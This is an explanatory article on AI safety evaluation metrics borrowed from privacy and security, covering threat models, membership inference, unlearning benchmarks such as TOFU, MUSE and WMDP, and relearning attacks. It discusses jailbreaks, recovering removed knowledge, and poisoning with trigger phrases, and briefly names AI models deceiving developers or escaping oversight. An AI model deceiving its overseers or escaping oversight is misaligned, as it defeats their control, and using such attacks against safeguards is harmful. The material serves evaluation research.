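# AI safety evaluations that borrow privacy and security metrics without their threat models

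## What does a privacy or security metric assume?

AI safety evaluations test whether artificial intelligence systems are likely to cause harm. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers run the tests. Companies and regulators use the results when deciding whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs.

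The results of AI safety evaluations are usually numbers, and several of the most common metrics come from the older fields of data privacy, which protects the people whose records a system holds, and computer security, which protects systems from attackers. Specialists in those fields designed each metric for a particular purpose, with assumptions about who attacks, what the attacker can access and what counts as success. These assumptions do not always hold when an evaluator uses the same metric to argue that an AI system is safe.

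### Numbers and the claims they support

A metric is a rule for turning observations of a system into a number or a grade. The *intended guarantee* is the safety claim that the metric is meant to support, for example that a model gives no useful help with making weapons. What a metric measures can differ considerably from what the guarantee claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model can provide certain information from whether that information helps a malicious actor. A high score on a biology test answers the first question, but it bears on the second only with further evidence, such as how easily the same person could find the material elsewhere. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses the word "warrant" for the reasoning that has to connect a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test items) to a claim about a model.

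*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a lack of validity with a deliberately silly example, in which an evaluator defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and anyone could apply it, but the count would have nothing to do with safety. Repeatability does not guarantee validity either, since a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about AI tests in general.

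The validity of a privacy or security metric depends above all on its *threat model*, a statement of who or what may cause harm, with what goal, knowledge, access and budget, and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. The paper concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. If a researcher claims that a classifier resists such inputs but sets no limits on the attacker, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could alter the classifier's internal parameters. Once the researcher states the limits, other people can try to prove the claim wrong.

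Bicycle lock grades also assume particular kinds of attack. Sold Secure, a British body that tests locks, awards grades such as Bronze, Silver, Gold and Diamond based on the tools its testers use and the time they spend. Cycling UK's *Grinder-resistant locks* (2025) notes that even the Diamond standard has no specification for angle grinders, so its tester attacked the locks directly instead of relying on the grade. The grade supports no claim about how well a lock resists a grinder, though it remains a useful guide to other kinds of attack, as Cycling UK also pointed out. Buyers also need to know the tests behind the grades to compare them. According to Sold Secure's *Powered Cycle* guide, Gold on the scale for motorcycles and e-bikes offers the same security as Diamond on the scale for pedal cycles, because testers use identical tools, methods and time limits for both.

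### Two source fields and their games

Privacy researchers study whether an observer can learn something about a person from a system, even if the system is working exactly as its owner intended. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a model that a hospital might train on the records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was infected. Other attackers try to infer a missing attribute of a known person or to reconstruct whole records.

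Security researchers study whether an attacker can break a stated property of a system. The traditional properties are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (outsiders cannot tamper with data or behaviour) and availability (legitimate users can get service when they need it). Only a violation of the stated property counts as a security failure. Security engineers also follow a convention, Kerckhoffs' principle, of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only a small, replaceable secret such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning.

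Both fields derive their metrics from a game between an attacker and a defender, an idea from cryptography. In the basic privacy game in the survey by Salem and colleagues, a referee called the "challenger" draws a set of training records from a population. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The challenger trains a model on the training set and gives the attacker the model and the chosen record. The attacker has to guess whether the record came from the training set, a task called membership inference.

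The simplest score for the game is the share of rounds that the adversary wins. On its own this share can mislead. If the adversary has to guess an attribute that takes only one value, the success rate is 100 per cent and the model has leaked nothing. Cryptographers therefore prefer the adversary's *advantage*, which compares success with what the adversary could have managed without seeing the model:

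advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the coin game, the baseline is one half. An adversary who guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means the model was no help and 1 means a perfect attack.

The meaning of the score depends on the rules of the game. The adversary may only be able to query the model ("black-box" access) or may have all its parameters ("white-box" access). The score measures the risk to an average person if the challenger picks the record at random, but the risk to the most exposed person, who is often unusual, if the adversary picks it. Salem and colleagues found published versions of the membership game that looked alike but differed in details that could change the results substantially.

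In the corresponding security game, the defender fixes a system and the attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. Carlini and colleagues describe a common score for image classifiers: take many ordinary images, let the attacker alter each one within a fixed limit (a norm-bounded perturbation), record the worst error the attacker can cause on each, and average the results. The limit is part of the formula, so the score under one limit does not give the score under another. Searching for the worst case can also reveal rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, an evaluator who runs a million has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

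### Three safety goals

People who borrow these scores for AI safety want at least three different things from them. One is to prevent misuse, in which a person uses a model to harm others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attacks on predictive systems by whether they target availability, integrity or privacy. For systems that generate text or images, it adds "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. The attacker may be an ordinary paying customer, and the victim may never have used the system.

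Another goal is to remove a dangerous ability from the model altogether, so that no safeguard is needed to suppress it. Models acquire a wide range of abilities from broad training data, and developers use later rounds of training to curb the harmful ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may then try to recover or re-enable what the developers curbed. Their chances of success depend on their access to the model. Someone who can only send requests has fewer options than someone who can change the model's parameters because the developer has published them or sells further training as a service. Anyone who guarantees that the ability is gone has to specify which of these attackers the guarantee covers.

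The remaining goal is to prevent harmful conduct by the model itself. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety policy on models that undermine their safeguards and Google DeepMind's on models that interfere with their operators' ability to redirect them or shut them down. California law counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents. Such cases may involve no outside attacker. A threat model can still describe them by treating the AI system, rather than a human, as the adversary, but the evaluator then has to ask what the system knows about the test.

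The two fields and the three goals differ in who causes the harm, who suffers it, what counts as failure, and whether a single failure defeats the guarantee.

| Field or goal | Who causes harm | Who is harmed | What counts as failure | Is one failure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | An observer with some access to the system | The person whose data the system holds | The observer learns more about the person than they could without the system | For that person, yes, even if the average risk is low |
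| Security | An attacker within stated limits | The system's owner and those who rely on it | A stated property breaks | Usually yes, if the attacker can repeat it |
| Preventing misuse | A person who uses the model for harm | Mostly third parties | The model gives real help towards the harm | It depends on how much the help adds and how severe the harm is |
| Removing a dangerous ability | Anyone who holds or can retrain the model | Mostly third parties | The ability remains, or returns at a cost the attacker can afford | Often yes, if others can copy the restored model |
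| Preventing harmful conduct by the model | The model, with or without human prompting | Users, operators or the public | The model acts harmfully or escapes oversight | For a catastrophic act, yes; for minor errors, the rate matters |

The last column causes the most trouble when a number from one row is reused in another. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain the difference through probability. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data. But a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time an attacker deliberately creates the conditions that trigger it. A failure rate of one in a million can therefore be excellent evidence about accidents but almost no evidence about deliberate misuse.

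### Is security part of safety?

Specialists disagree about where AI safety ends and AI security begins, and whether there is a boundary at all. As *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) recounts, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the abbreviation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both ideas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that even in English, "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from cyberattack or to the effects of advanced AI on national security.

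Those who distinguish safety from security do so in different ways. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish them by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack, and each needs its own tools. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs an authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

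Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead defines safety as protecting the world from harm by the system, and security as protecting the system from outside threats. On this view, the methods security engineers use to rank threats to a system are poorly suited to measuring harms the system causes. Singhal adds that a security policy has an owner who decides what is allowed, whereas safety means keeping risk to a level that society will tolerate. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people are safe from guns also depends on laws, training and habits.

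The opposing view is that security is part of safety. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the International AI Safety Report takes this broader view and counts preventing malicious use as a safety aim. A good argument for this view is that AI systems can harm people through criminal misuse as well as through bugs, so a safety assessment that left out criminals would be incomplete. Khlaaf, who insists that safety and security have separate aims, allows that a safety assessment can often include a threat model, since a threat is one kind of hazard. Qi and colleagues report that a few writers instead treat safety as part of security.

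Misuse is hard to classify as a safety or a security problem. When a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, the criminal's intent makes it a security problem, but the direction of harm, from the code to its victims, makes it a safety problem. Qi and colleagues treat the broken safeguard as a security failure and any damage that follows as a safety failure. This distinction seems the most useful for judging a metric because it shows that evidence about one failure does not settle the other. A safeguard can break without anybody gaining a dangerous capability. A model with no safeguards can also help a criminal who asks plainly, and no security property has broken because nobody stated one. Even if security belongs wholly within safety, a security score is evidence for only the security part of a safety claim.

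### Errors in both directions

*False assurance* is confidence in a safety claim based on a result that is irrelevant to it. Khlaaf saw a risk of this in vocabulary alone, because developers who describe a model in established safety or security terms without doing the work those terms imply can mislead people about what the model has shown. The problem also occurs in security research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven defences against adversarial examples and urges people proposing new defences to define a realistic threat model.

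The opposite error is a *false alarm*, which is believing a system is dangerous because of a result that does not show it. This error is often at issue in arguments about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Critics cited by Qi and colleagues object that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions tend to be naive and impractical. If so, the jailbreak shows that the safeguard failed but is weak evidence that the model can help someone build a bomb. Qi and colleagues still consider such failures worth studying because the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. They also object to dismissing a safeguard entirely because a determined attacker can defeat it, since it may still do a good deal to reduce accidental harm.

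Measurement errors can exaggerate the risk further. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work in which automated graders overstated the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, by a factor of three to four. A threat model guards against overstating risk as well as understating it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated limits does not refute the defence, which never claimed to cover it, though the attack may reveal something important about how useful the defence is.

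The same evaluation can both understate and overstate a model's vulnerability. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, says that jailbreak research has mostly ignored attackers who work over several turns of conversation, although such attackers are very common. A model could therefore score well and still be vulnerable to them. The abstract also says that developers have moved away from judgmental refusals and that many benchmarks no longer match current safety policies. A test may therefore also count an answer as a successful attack when the developer would consider it acceptable.

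## Do privacy tests show that dangerous knowledge has been removed?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen data, knowledge or abilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety among the proposed uses of unlearning. Many of the tests for it come from privacy research, where the aim was to honour people's requests that companies delete their data.

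Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data "completely and quickly", according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but it can't do the same with a neural network, because training mixes the influence of each record with that of all the others. It could train a new model without the record, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawyers still debate whether the right to erasure covers trained models, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but machine-learning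 researchers have often assumed that it does and looked for cheaper methods than retraining.

### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers judge cheaper methods by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data. The unlearned model meets the standard of *retraining equivalence* if nobody could distinguish the two.

In symbols, let D be the training data and S the forget set, the data whose influence has to go. The remainder, D∖S, is the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set R of possible models,

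Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] = Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R]

Few methods for large models achieve this, so researchers also use an approximate form with two tolerances, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). They took it from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. For every D, S and R, both of these must hold:

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

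If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, an outcome can be at most about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. A positive δ permits a small extra difference. Setting both to zero gives the exact form again.

Neither form limits what the model can do. A model retrained without the forget set may still answer questions about it correctly because it learned the same facts from other sources, and a properly unlearned model should then answer them correctly too. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the definition covers only the knowledge added by training on the forget set.

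### The membership inference game

Checking these inequalities directly would require retraining a great many models, so evaluators usually look for traces of the forgotten records instead. They use a version of the membership inference game that adds an unlearning step. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common form of this game. The challenger trains the model as before, but unlearns the forget set before flipping the coin. The attacker then queries the unlearned model and has to tell a forgotten record from one that the model never trained on.

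Strong attackers in this game know the training and unlearning procedures. They can train "shadow models", imitations built on similar data, to learn how a model responds to records it has and has not seen.

The score is the true positive rate (the share of forgotten records that the attacker identifies as forgotten) minus the false positive rate (the share of unused records that the attacker identifies as forgotten). An attacker who flags 60 of 100 forgotten records and 45 of 100 unused ones scores 0.15. This score equals the advantage in the basic privacy game, which is twice the attacker's success rate minus one. With a fair coin, the success rate is (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, so the advantage is the difference between the two rates.

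Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, proved a link between the advantage and the two tolerances:

advantage ≤ 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

When δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 keeps every attacker's advantage below about 0.10. An ε of 1 allows an advantage of up to 0.92, and once ε exceeds about 1.1, the bound no longer limits the advantage. A low measured advantage does not show that ε is small, because the evaluator may have used a weak attack.

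Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that the attacker's method ranks a random forgotten record above a random unused one, so 0.5 is chance. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for language models, has a score called PrivLeak that compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

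The target is zero, and large values in either direction count as failures.

### Forget quality in the TOFU benchmark

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with fictitious authors. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 such authors and trained models on all the questions and answers. They then used four unlearning methods to try to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly where the models learned about them.

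For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator computes a *truth ratio*:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answer. If the model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the correct answer is clearly more probable. A ratio near 1 means that the probabilities are about equal. The evaluator calculates these ratios for the unlearned model and for a model trained only on the retain set, then compares the two groups of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value of that test is the *forget quality*. A low value means that the test detected a difference between the two models. If the value is high, there may still be a difference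 that the test did not detect.

None of the four methods reached the conventional threshold of 0.05 when removing two authors. Some did on the larger forget sets, but the models they produced had become unusable.

Maini and colleagues designed the benchmark with the right to be forgotten in mind, particularly for private individuals who appear in only a few documents. They deliberately left out "behavior level" unlearning, which aims to remove a model's bad behavior. Their design also makes removal cleaner than it would be for most hazardous knowledge, which has many sources. Each fact about a fictitious author has only one source, so removing that source should remove the fact.

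### How these measures reached safety work

Unlearning appeals to safety researchers because a jailbreak can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't have. Some policy documents have endorsed the idea. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* groups private data, copyrighted text and instructions for making dangerous substances together as content to erase. *BLUR* (2025), another benchmark, includes preventing answers about bioweapons among the uses of unlearning, and the general aim is still a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data.

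In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) list five dimensions for evaluating unlearning: whether forgetting extends to other wordings, whether harmless abilities survive, how efficient the method is, whether the model resists relearning, and whether it resists membership inference and inversion attacks (attempts to reconstruct training data). They call these simple metrics "not suitable for real-world safety circumstances". People can draw knowledge out of a model in many ways, and an evaluator who relies on a few measures may miss some of them. They recommend adversarial tests, including tests by attackers who can retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

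Barez and colleagues list membership inference as an optional measure for uses where privacy is the main concern. Including it is not in itself a mistake, but someone could wrongly use the list as a safety checklist. Much of the research already measures privacy and safety separately. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the membership score to measure privacy and separate detectors to check whether an image generator still produces sexual content. Other researchers use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Safety work seems to have borrowed the retrained model as its ideal more widely than the membership score.

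### A record and an ability

The retrained model is a poor standard for safety because removing a record doesn't necessarily remove an ability. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, a model learns to recognise shapes from many circles and a few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without them still recognises circles, including the two that were removed, because many others remain in its training data, and it fails only on the star. Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for removing the influence of the chosen examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind those examples represent.

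A measure of memorisation by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which Triantafillou and colleagues use, gives the difference a number:

memorisation of a record = Pr[correct answer if the record is in the training data] − Pr[correct answer if it is not]

The score is high for unusual examples, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair", because the model could not have guessed the label. It is low for a fact that appears in hundreds of documents. If a model answers a chemistry question correctly 90 per cent of the time with a paper in its training data and 88 per cent of the time without it, the paper's score is 0.02, and removing it would barely reduce the model's ability to answer the question.

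Unlearning used for deletion protects the people in the data, while unlearning used to prevent misuse mostly protects third parties. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs a method that works, and has no reason to care whether a particular paper was in the training set.

Safety also requires a different standard from privacy. A person who asks a company to delete a record wants the model to be as if the company had never used that record. By definition, no model meets that request better than one retrained without it. But a safety guarantee limits what the model can help people do, and a retrained model may exceed that limit. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which the ideal is a model that never saw any example of the unwanted behaviour. This does not entirely solve the problem, because such a model may work out the behaviour from other material. They also concede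 that developers may be unable to identify every example in practice.

### Removed data can come back through inference

Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Suppressing a model's outputs may leave the influence of the training data in its parameters, and removing training data may not change the outputs. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do contain people's own photographs in which he appears, such as those taken at Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas produces a recognisable image of him. It is already equivalent to a model perfectly retrained without the copyrighted pictures, so an unlearned model that matched it would meet the retraining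 standard and still generate images of Mickey Mouse.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. If a company retrains a medical model without one patient's record, a user who enters that patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about their health, because the model learned from similar patients. The fourth is between outputs and their uses, since a harmless detail about one chemical reaction may give someone the information they lacked to cause harm. The fifth is that unlearning has side effects, sometimes on answers about seemingly unrelated facts. Cooper and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing everything that could lead to such a formula would therefore mean removing high-school chemistry too.

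*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that users can reintroduce removed knowledge through the prompt, a process it calls "ununlearning". This is possible because language models can pick up a new task or concept from the prompt alone (in-context learning). Suppose that a model knows about cats and zebras and that its developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras. Similarly, a model that has never seen the word "bomb" could still help to design one if the user describes its properties and the model knows enough chemistry. Even exact unlearning allows this, so the paper concludes that developers also need to filter the model's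 inputs and outputs.

This argument rests on constructed examples, and Shumailov and colleagues do not measure how much help a real attacker would get. The user has to supply the missing information, so the danger depends on how much the model adds to what they already know. It would be a serious problem if the model could produce a great deal of expert reasoning from a short definition, but a user who has to paste in the whole recipe gains much less.

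### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has trained a model on 1,000 papers about dangerous pathogens and on ordinary biology textbooks. A capable reader could work out most of what the papers contain from the textbooks. An evaluator gives the model a multiple-choice hazard test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The evaluator also runs the membership game, where the unused records are other pathogen papers that the model was not trained on.

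| Model | Removed papers flagged | Unused papers flagged | Attacker's advantage | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 70% |
| Retrained without the papers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 68% |
| Altered to lose the subject as well | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 30% |

After the developer retrains the model without the papers, the privacy result is perfect. The attacker does no better than chance, and the model meets retraining equivalence because it is the retrained model. But the hazard score has fallen by only two points. Offering the privacy result as evidence that the model can no longer help with pathogens would give false assurance, even though the measurements were correct.

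### When a safer model fails the privacy test

The last row of the table shows the reverse error. The developer used a cruder method that damages the model's knowledge of the whole subject, and most severely its responses to the removed papers. Those responses are so odd that an attacker can tell which papers the developer targeted. This model therefore has the worst privacy score of the three, even though it is by far the safest on the hazard test.

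MUSE counts this kind of result as a failure, which it calls "over-unlearning", because an abnormally poor response to a record can reveal that the record was once in the training data. This is correct for privacy. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) found the same pattern in experiments with TOFU's fictitious authors. One of the eleven methods it tested was RMU, which was introduced to remove hazardous knowledge. RMU forgot the authors thoroughly but failed the membership leakage test, and it also damaged what the model should have kept. None of the eleven methods passed on all four qualities the paper measured.

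*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in image generators. When prompted to imitate Van Gogh's style, models trained without it consistently produced a particular wrong style. Two unlearning methods with near-perfect scores for removing the style produced images that did not resemble that wrong style and were inconsistent with each other. Cho and colleagues treat this as a failure because the unlearned models do not behave like models that never learned the style. That judgment fits if the goal is retraining equivalence, but a developer who only needs the style to be gone could reasonably call the result a success, provided that nobody can easily bring the style back.

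A low hazard score may mean that a model's dangerous knowledge is hidden rather than gone, so researchers also run relearning tests, training the model further to see how quickly the knowledge returns. Traces of removal can also make a model less safe. Shumailov and colleagues note that a malicious user can infer from a model's refusal to describe a particular recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing. Evaluators should therefore not ignore a failed privacy test, but the failure does not show that the model is still dangerous.

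### Unreliable even for privacy

Membership inference also has problems in the field it came from. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied how removing the most exposed records affects the privacy of those that remain. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of a set of 50,000 small images, measured how easily an attacker could identify each image, removed the 5,000 most exposed and repeated the process. In the original data, an attacker who wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of unused images could correctly identify 1.5 per cent of the training images. Among the 45,000 safer images the figure was 0.1 per cent, so the researchers expected the same figure after the removal, but they found 0.6 per cent. Removing the most unusual images had turned others into outliers. Noise, duplicate images and the smaller size of the dataset did not explain the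 effect.

A developer can therefore fully comply with a deletion request and still leave other people's data more exposed. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that privacy also worsened for many of the retained records in another image classifier after unlearning. A membership test run only on the forget set would not detect this.

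The score is also poorly calibrated, because retraining is by definition the best possible result but may not score best. In one of the experiments by Tu and colleagues, four approximate methods outscored retraining on a common membership measure, each by less than 0.01. This can happen because attacks make mistakes, and some records look like training data whether or not the model has seen them. Tu and colleagues propose a "SWAP test" to correct for this. The evaluator runs the game once, exchanges the forgotten and unused records, runs it again and averages the two signed results. If an attack flags certain records regardless of their history, the effects on the two runs cancel, so retraining always gets an advantage of zero. The test does not make the attacks any stronger, and a model that had undergone no unlearning still scored 0.587 on a scale where 1 is perfect unlearning.

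A low average can hide the complete exposure of a few records. If an attacker can identify 10 of 1,000 forgotten records with certainty and can only guess at the rest, the average advantage is just 0.01. Naderloui and colleagues criticise evaluators for relying on averages and for choosing records at random, when unusual records are the most at risk. Their own attack examines vulnerable records one by one. Against one unlearning method, it identified up to 54 per cent of targeted word sequences from a language model while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unused ones. They separately test whether the unlearned model treats each record as a retrained model would, because the two models can differ without revealing who was in the data.

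The game is hard to run on large language models. It needs records that the model has certainly never seen, and Maini and colleagues describe how difficult it is to establish what a training set of trillions of words contains. A supposedly unused article may be there as a copy or a close paraphrase. If the evaluator chooses recent articles to avoid this, the attack may detect their date rather than their absence from the training data. Strong attacks also need many shadow models, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the computation this takes as a reason for considering membership inference unsuitable for large language models. The attack behind PrivLeak, which uses the least likely words in a passage, takes less computation, but according to *EvoMU* (2026) its results can vary widely from one random sample of the data to another.

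Researchers disagree on what counts as a good score. In MUSE, the AUC should be close to the retrained model's. *Less is More* (2026) uses that comparison but also measures distance from 0.5, and in *SOUL* (2024) a lower AUC is better. Under SOUL's convention, an AUC of 0.2 would be excellent, although an attacker could reverse the guesses and get 0.8. The definition of forget quality has also changed. SOUL defines it as one minus a p-value, so a detectable difference between the forget and retain sets counts as success. In *KUDA* (2026), the goal for forgotten material is a truth ratio of about 1, whatever a retrained model would score. This goal is closer to the absolute limit that safety needs, but it differs from the test that Maini and colleagues designed.

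Forget quality also depends on the wording of the reference answers. Cho and colleagues applied a simple unlearning method to a model that had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors, and the base-10 logarithm of its forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. The model could still reproduce the forgotten answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the reworded ones, the figure dropped to −31.05. This is strong evidence against treating a better score as partial success, but weaker evidence against the test itself, because the model still failed by the usual standard. A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the 0.05 threshold. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives cases in which several of TOFU's other scores fell sharply although the answers still contained key details.

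Cho and colleagues propose a broader comparison called FADE. The evaluator samples answers from both the unlearned and the retrained model and measures the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. A score of zero means the two behave alike. By this measure, many unlearning methods left models further from the retrained one than they were before unlearning. FADE is a better test of retraining equivalence because it does not depend on a few fixed answers, but for the same reason it penalises a model with less knowledge than the retrained one.

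The privacy fix that Tiwary and colleagues propose would not help against some forms of misuse. Their system uses the original model to draft each answer. It then compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the draft, and rejects drafts that appear to draw on the forget set. With this arrangement, every unlearning method they tested matched the retrained model on membership leakage. But the original model still has all its knowledge, and anyone who obtained its parameters could use it without the check.

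### Where the privacy test fits

Retraining equivalence is still a reasonable standard for deletion requests. If a hospital trained a model on a patient's record without consent, the patient objects to the use of the record, and a model that never used it would resolve that objection. Cooper and colleagues note that it may not matter if the model can still make inferences about the patient, as long as these come from data the hospital was entitled to use. Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the most viable application of unlearning because the task is to remove specific, identifiable records. For this purpose, an evaluator can reasonably run strong membership inference attacks on the most exposed records, compare the model with a retrained one, and check how the deletion affects people whose data remain.

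The standard also suits some safety problems. An attacker may slip poisoned records into the training data so that a secret phrase triggers harmful behaviour. If nothing else in the data teaches the model to respond to that phrase, a model retrained without the poisoned records won't have the trigger, and neither will an unlearned model that matches it. More generally, Triantafillou and colleagues state that removing records and removing a behaviour are the same task when the forget set contains every training example of the behaviour. Even then, the evaluator should test for the behaviour directly, in case the model can reconstruct it from what remains.

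## What do attempts to restore removed knowledge prove?

Researchers who want to know whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge usually try to recover it. They test the model with exam questions, search for prompts that elicit the right answers, or train the model further and test it again. These tests are more relevant to misuse than membership inference or retraining equivalence. But a model can do well on an exam without having the dangerous knowledge, and further training can add knowledge it did not have.

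### The WMDP questions

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, plus a set on chemistry. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so the test can be public. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Evaluators usually count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would refuse to discuss the question gets a score.

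A model can answer many of the questions on the biology test without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. Three language models that saw only the answer options, without the questions, scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the test. When the researchers dropped those questions, the score of a model they had trained fell from 52.8 to 43.2 per cent.

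*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a warning from WMDP's creators that using the benchmark alone could give a "false sense of model safety", and cites several papers that used it alone anyway. It also reports that most unlearning papers state no threat model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues assumed the mildest one they thought reasonable, a user with no hostile intent who asks ordinary questions. They took harmless exam questions that an unlearned model should still answer and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text the model was supposed to forget. The correct option was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, the method designed alongside WMDP, fell by 28 per cent, to near chance. RMU had apparently made the model react badly to the term, and the standard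 check on its remaining abilities had missed this.

Thaker and colleagues also examined a method that used a classifier to recognise hazardous questions. The classifier had learned that the harmless questions often came under a heading containing the word "college". Without the headings, it was right only 37 per cent of the time.

### A user's prompts and an owner's parameters

Multiple-choice and prompting tests mostly represent a user of a hosted model, who can send text and read the replies. The provider can filter both and close the account. Relearning tests represent someone who holds an open-weight model and can retrain it, alter its internal activations and delete any filters. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also includes customers who pay for fine-tuning, or further training, on their own data. Some prompting tests are hard to classify, because the evaluator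 needs the model's parameters to search for the prompt, but anyone could then type it.

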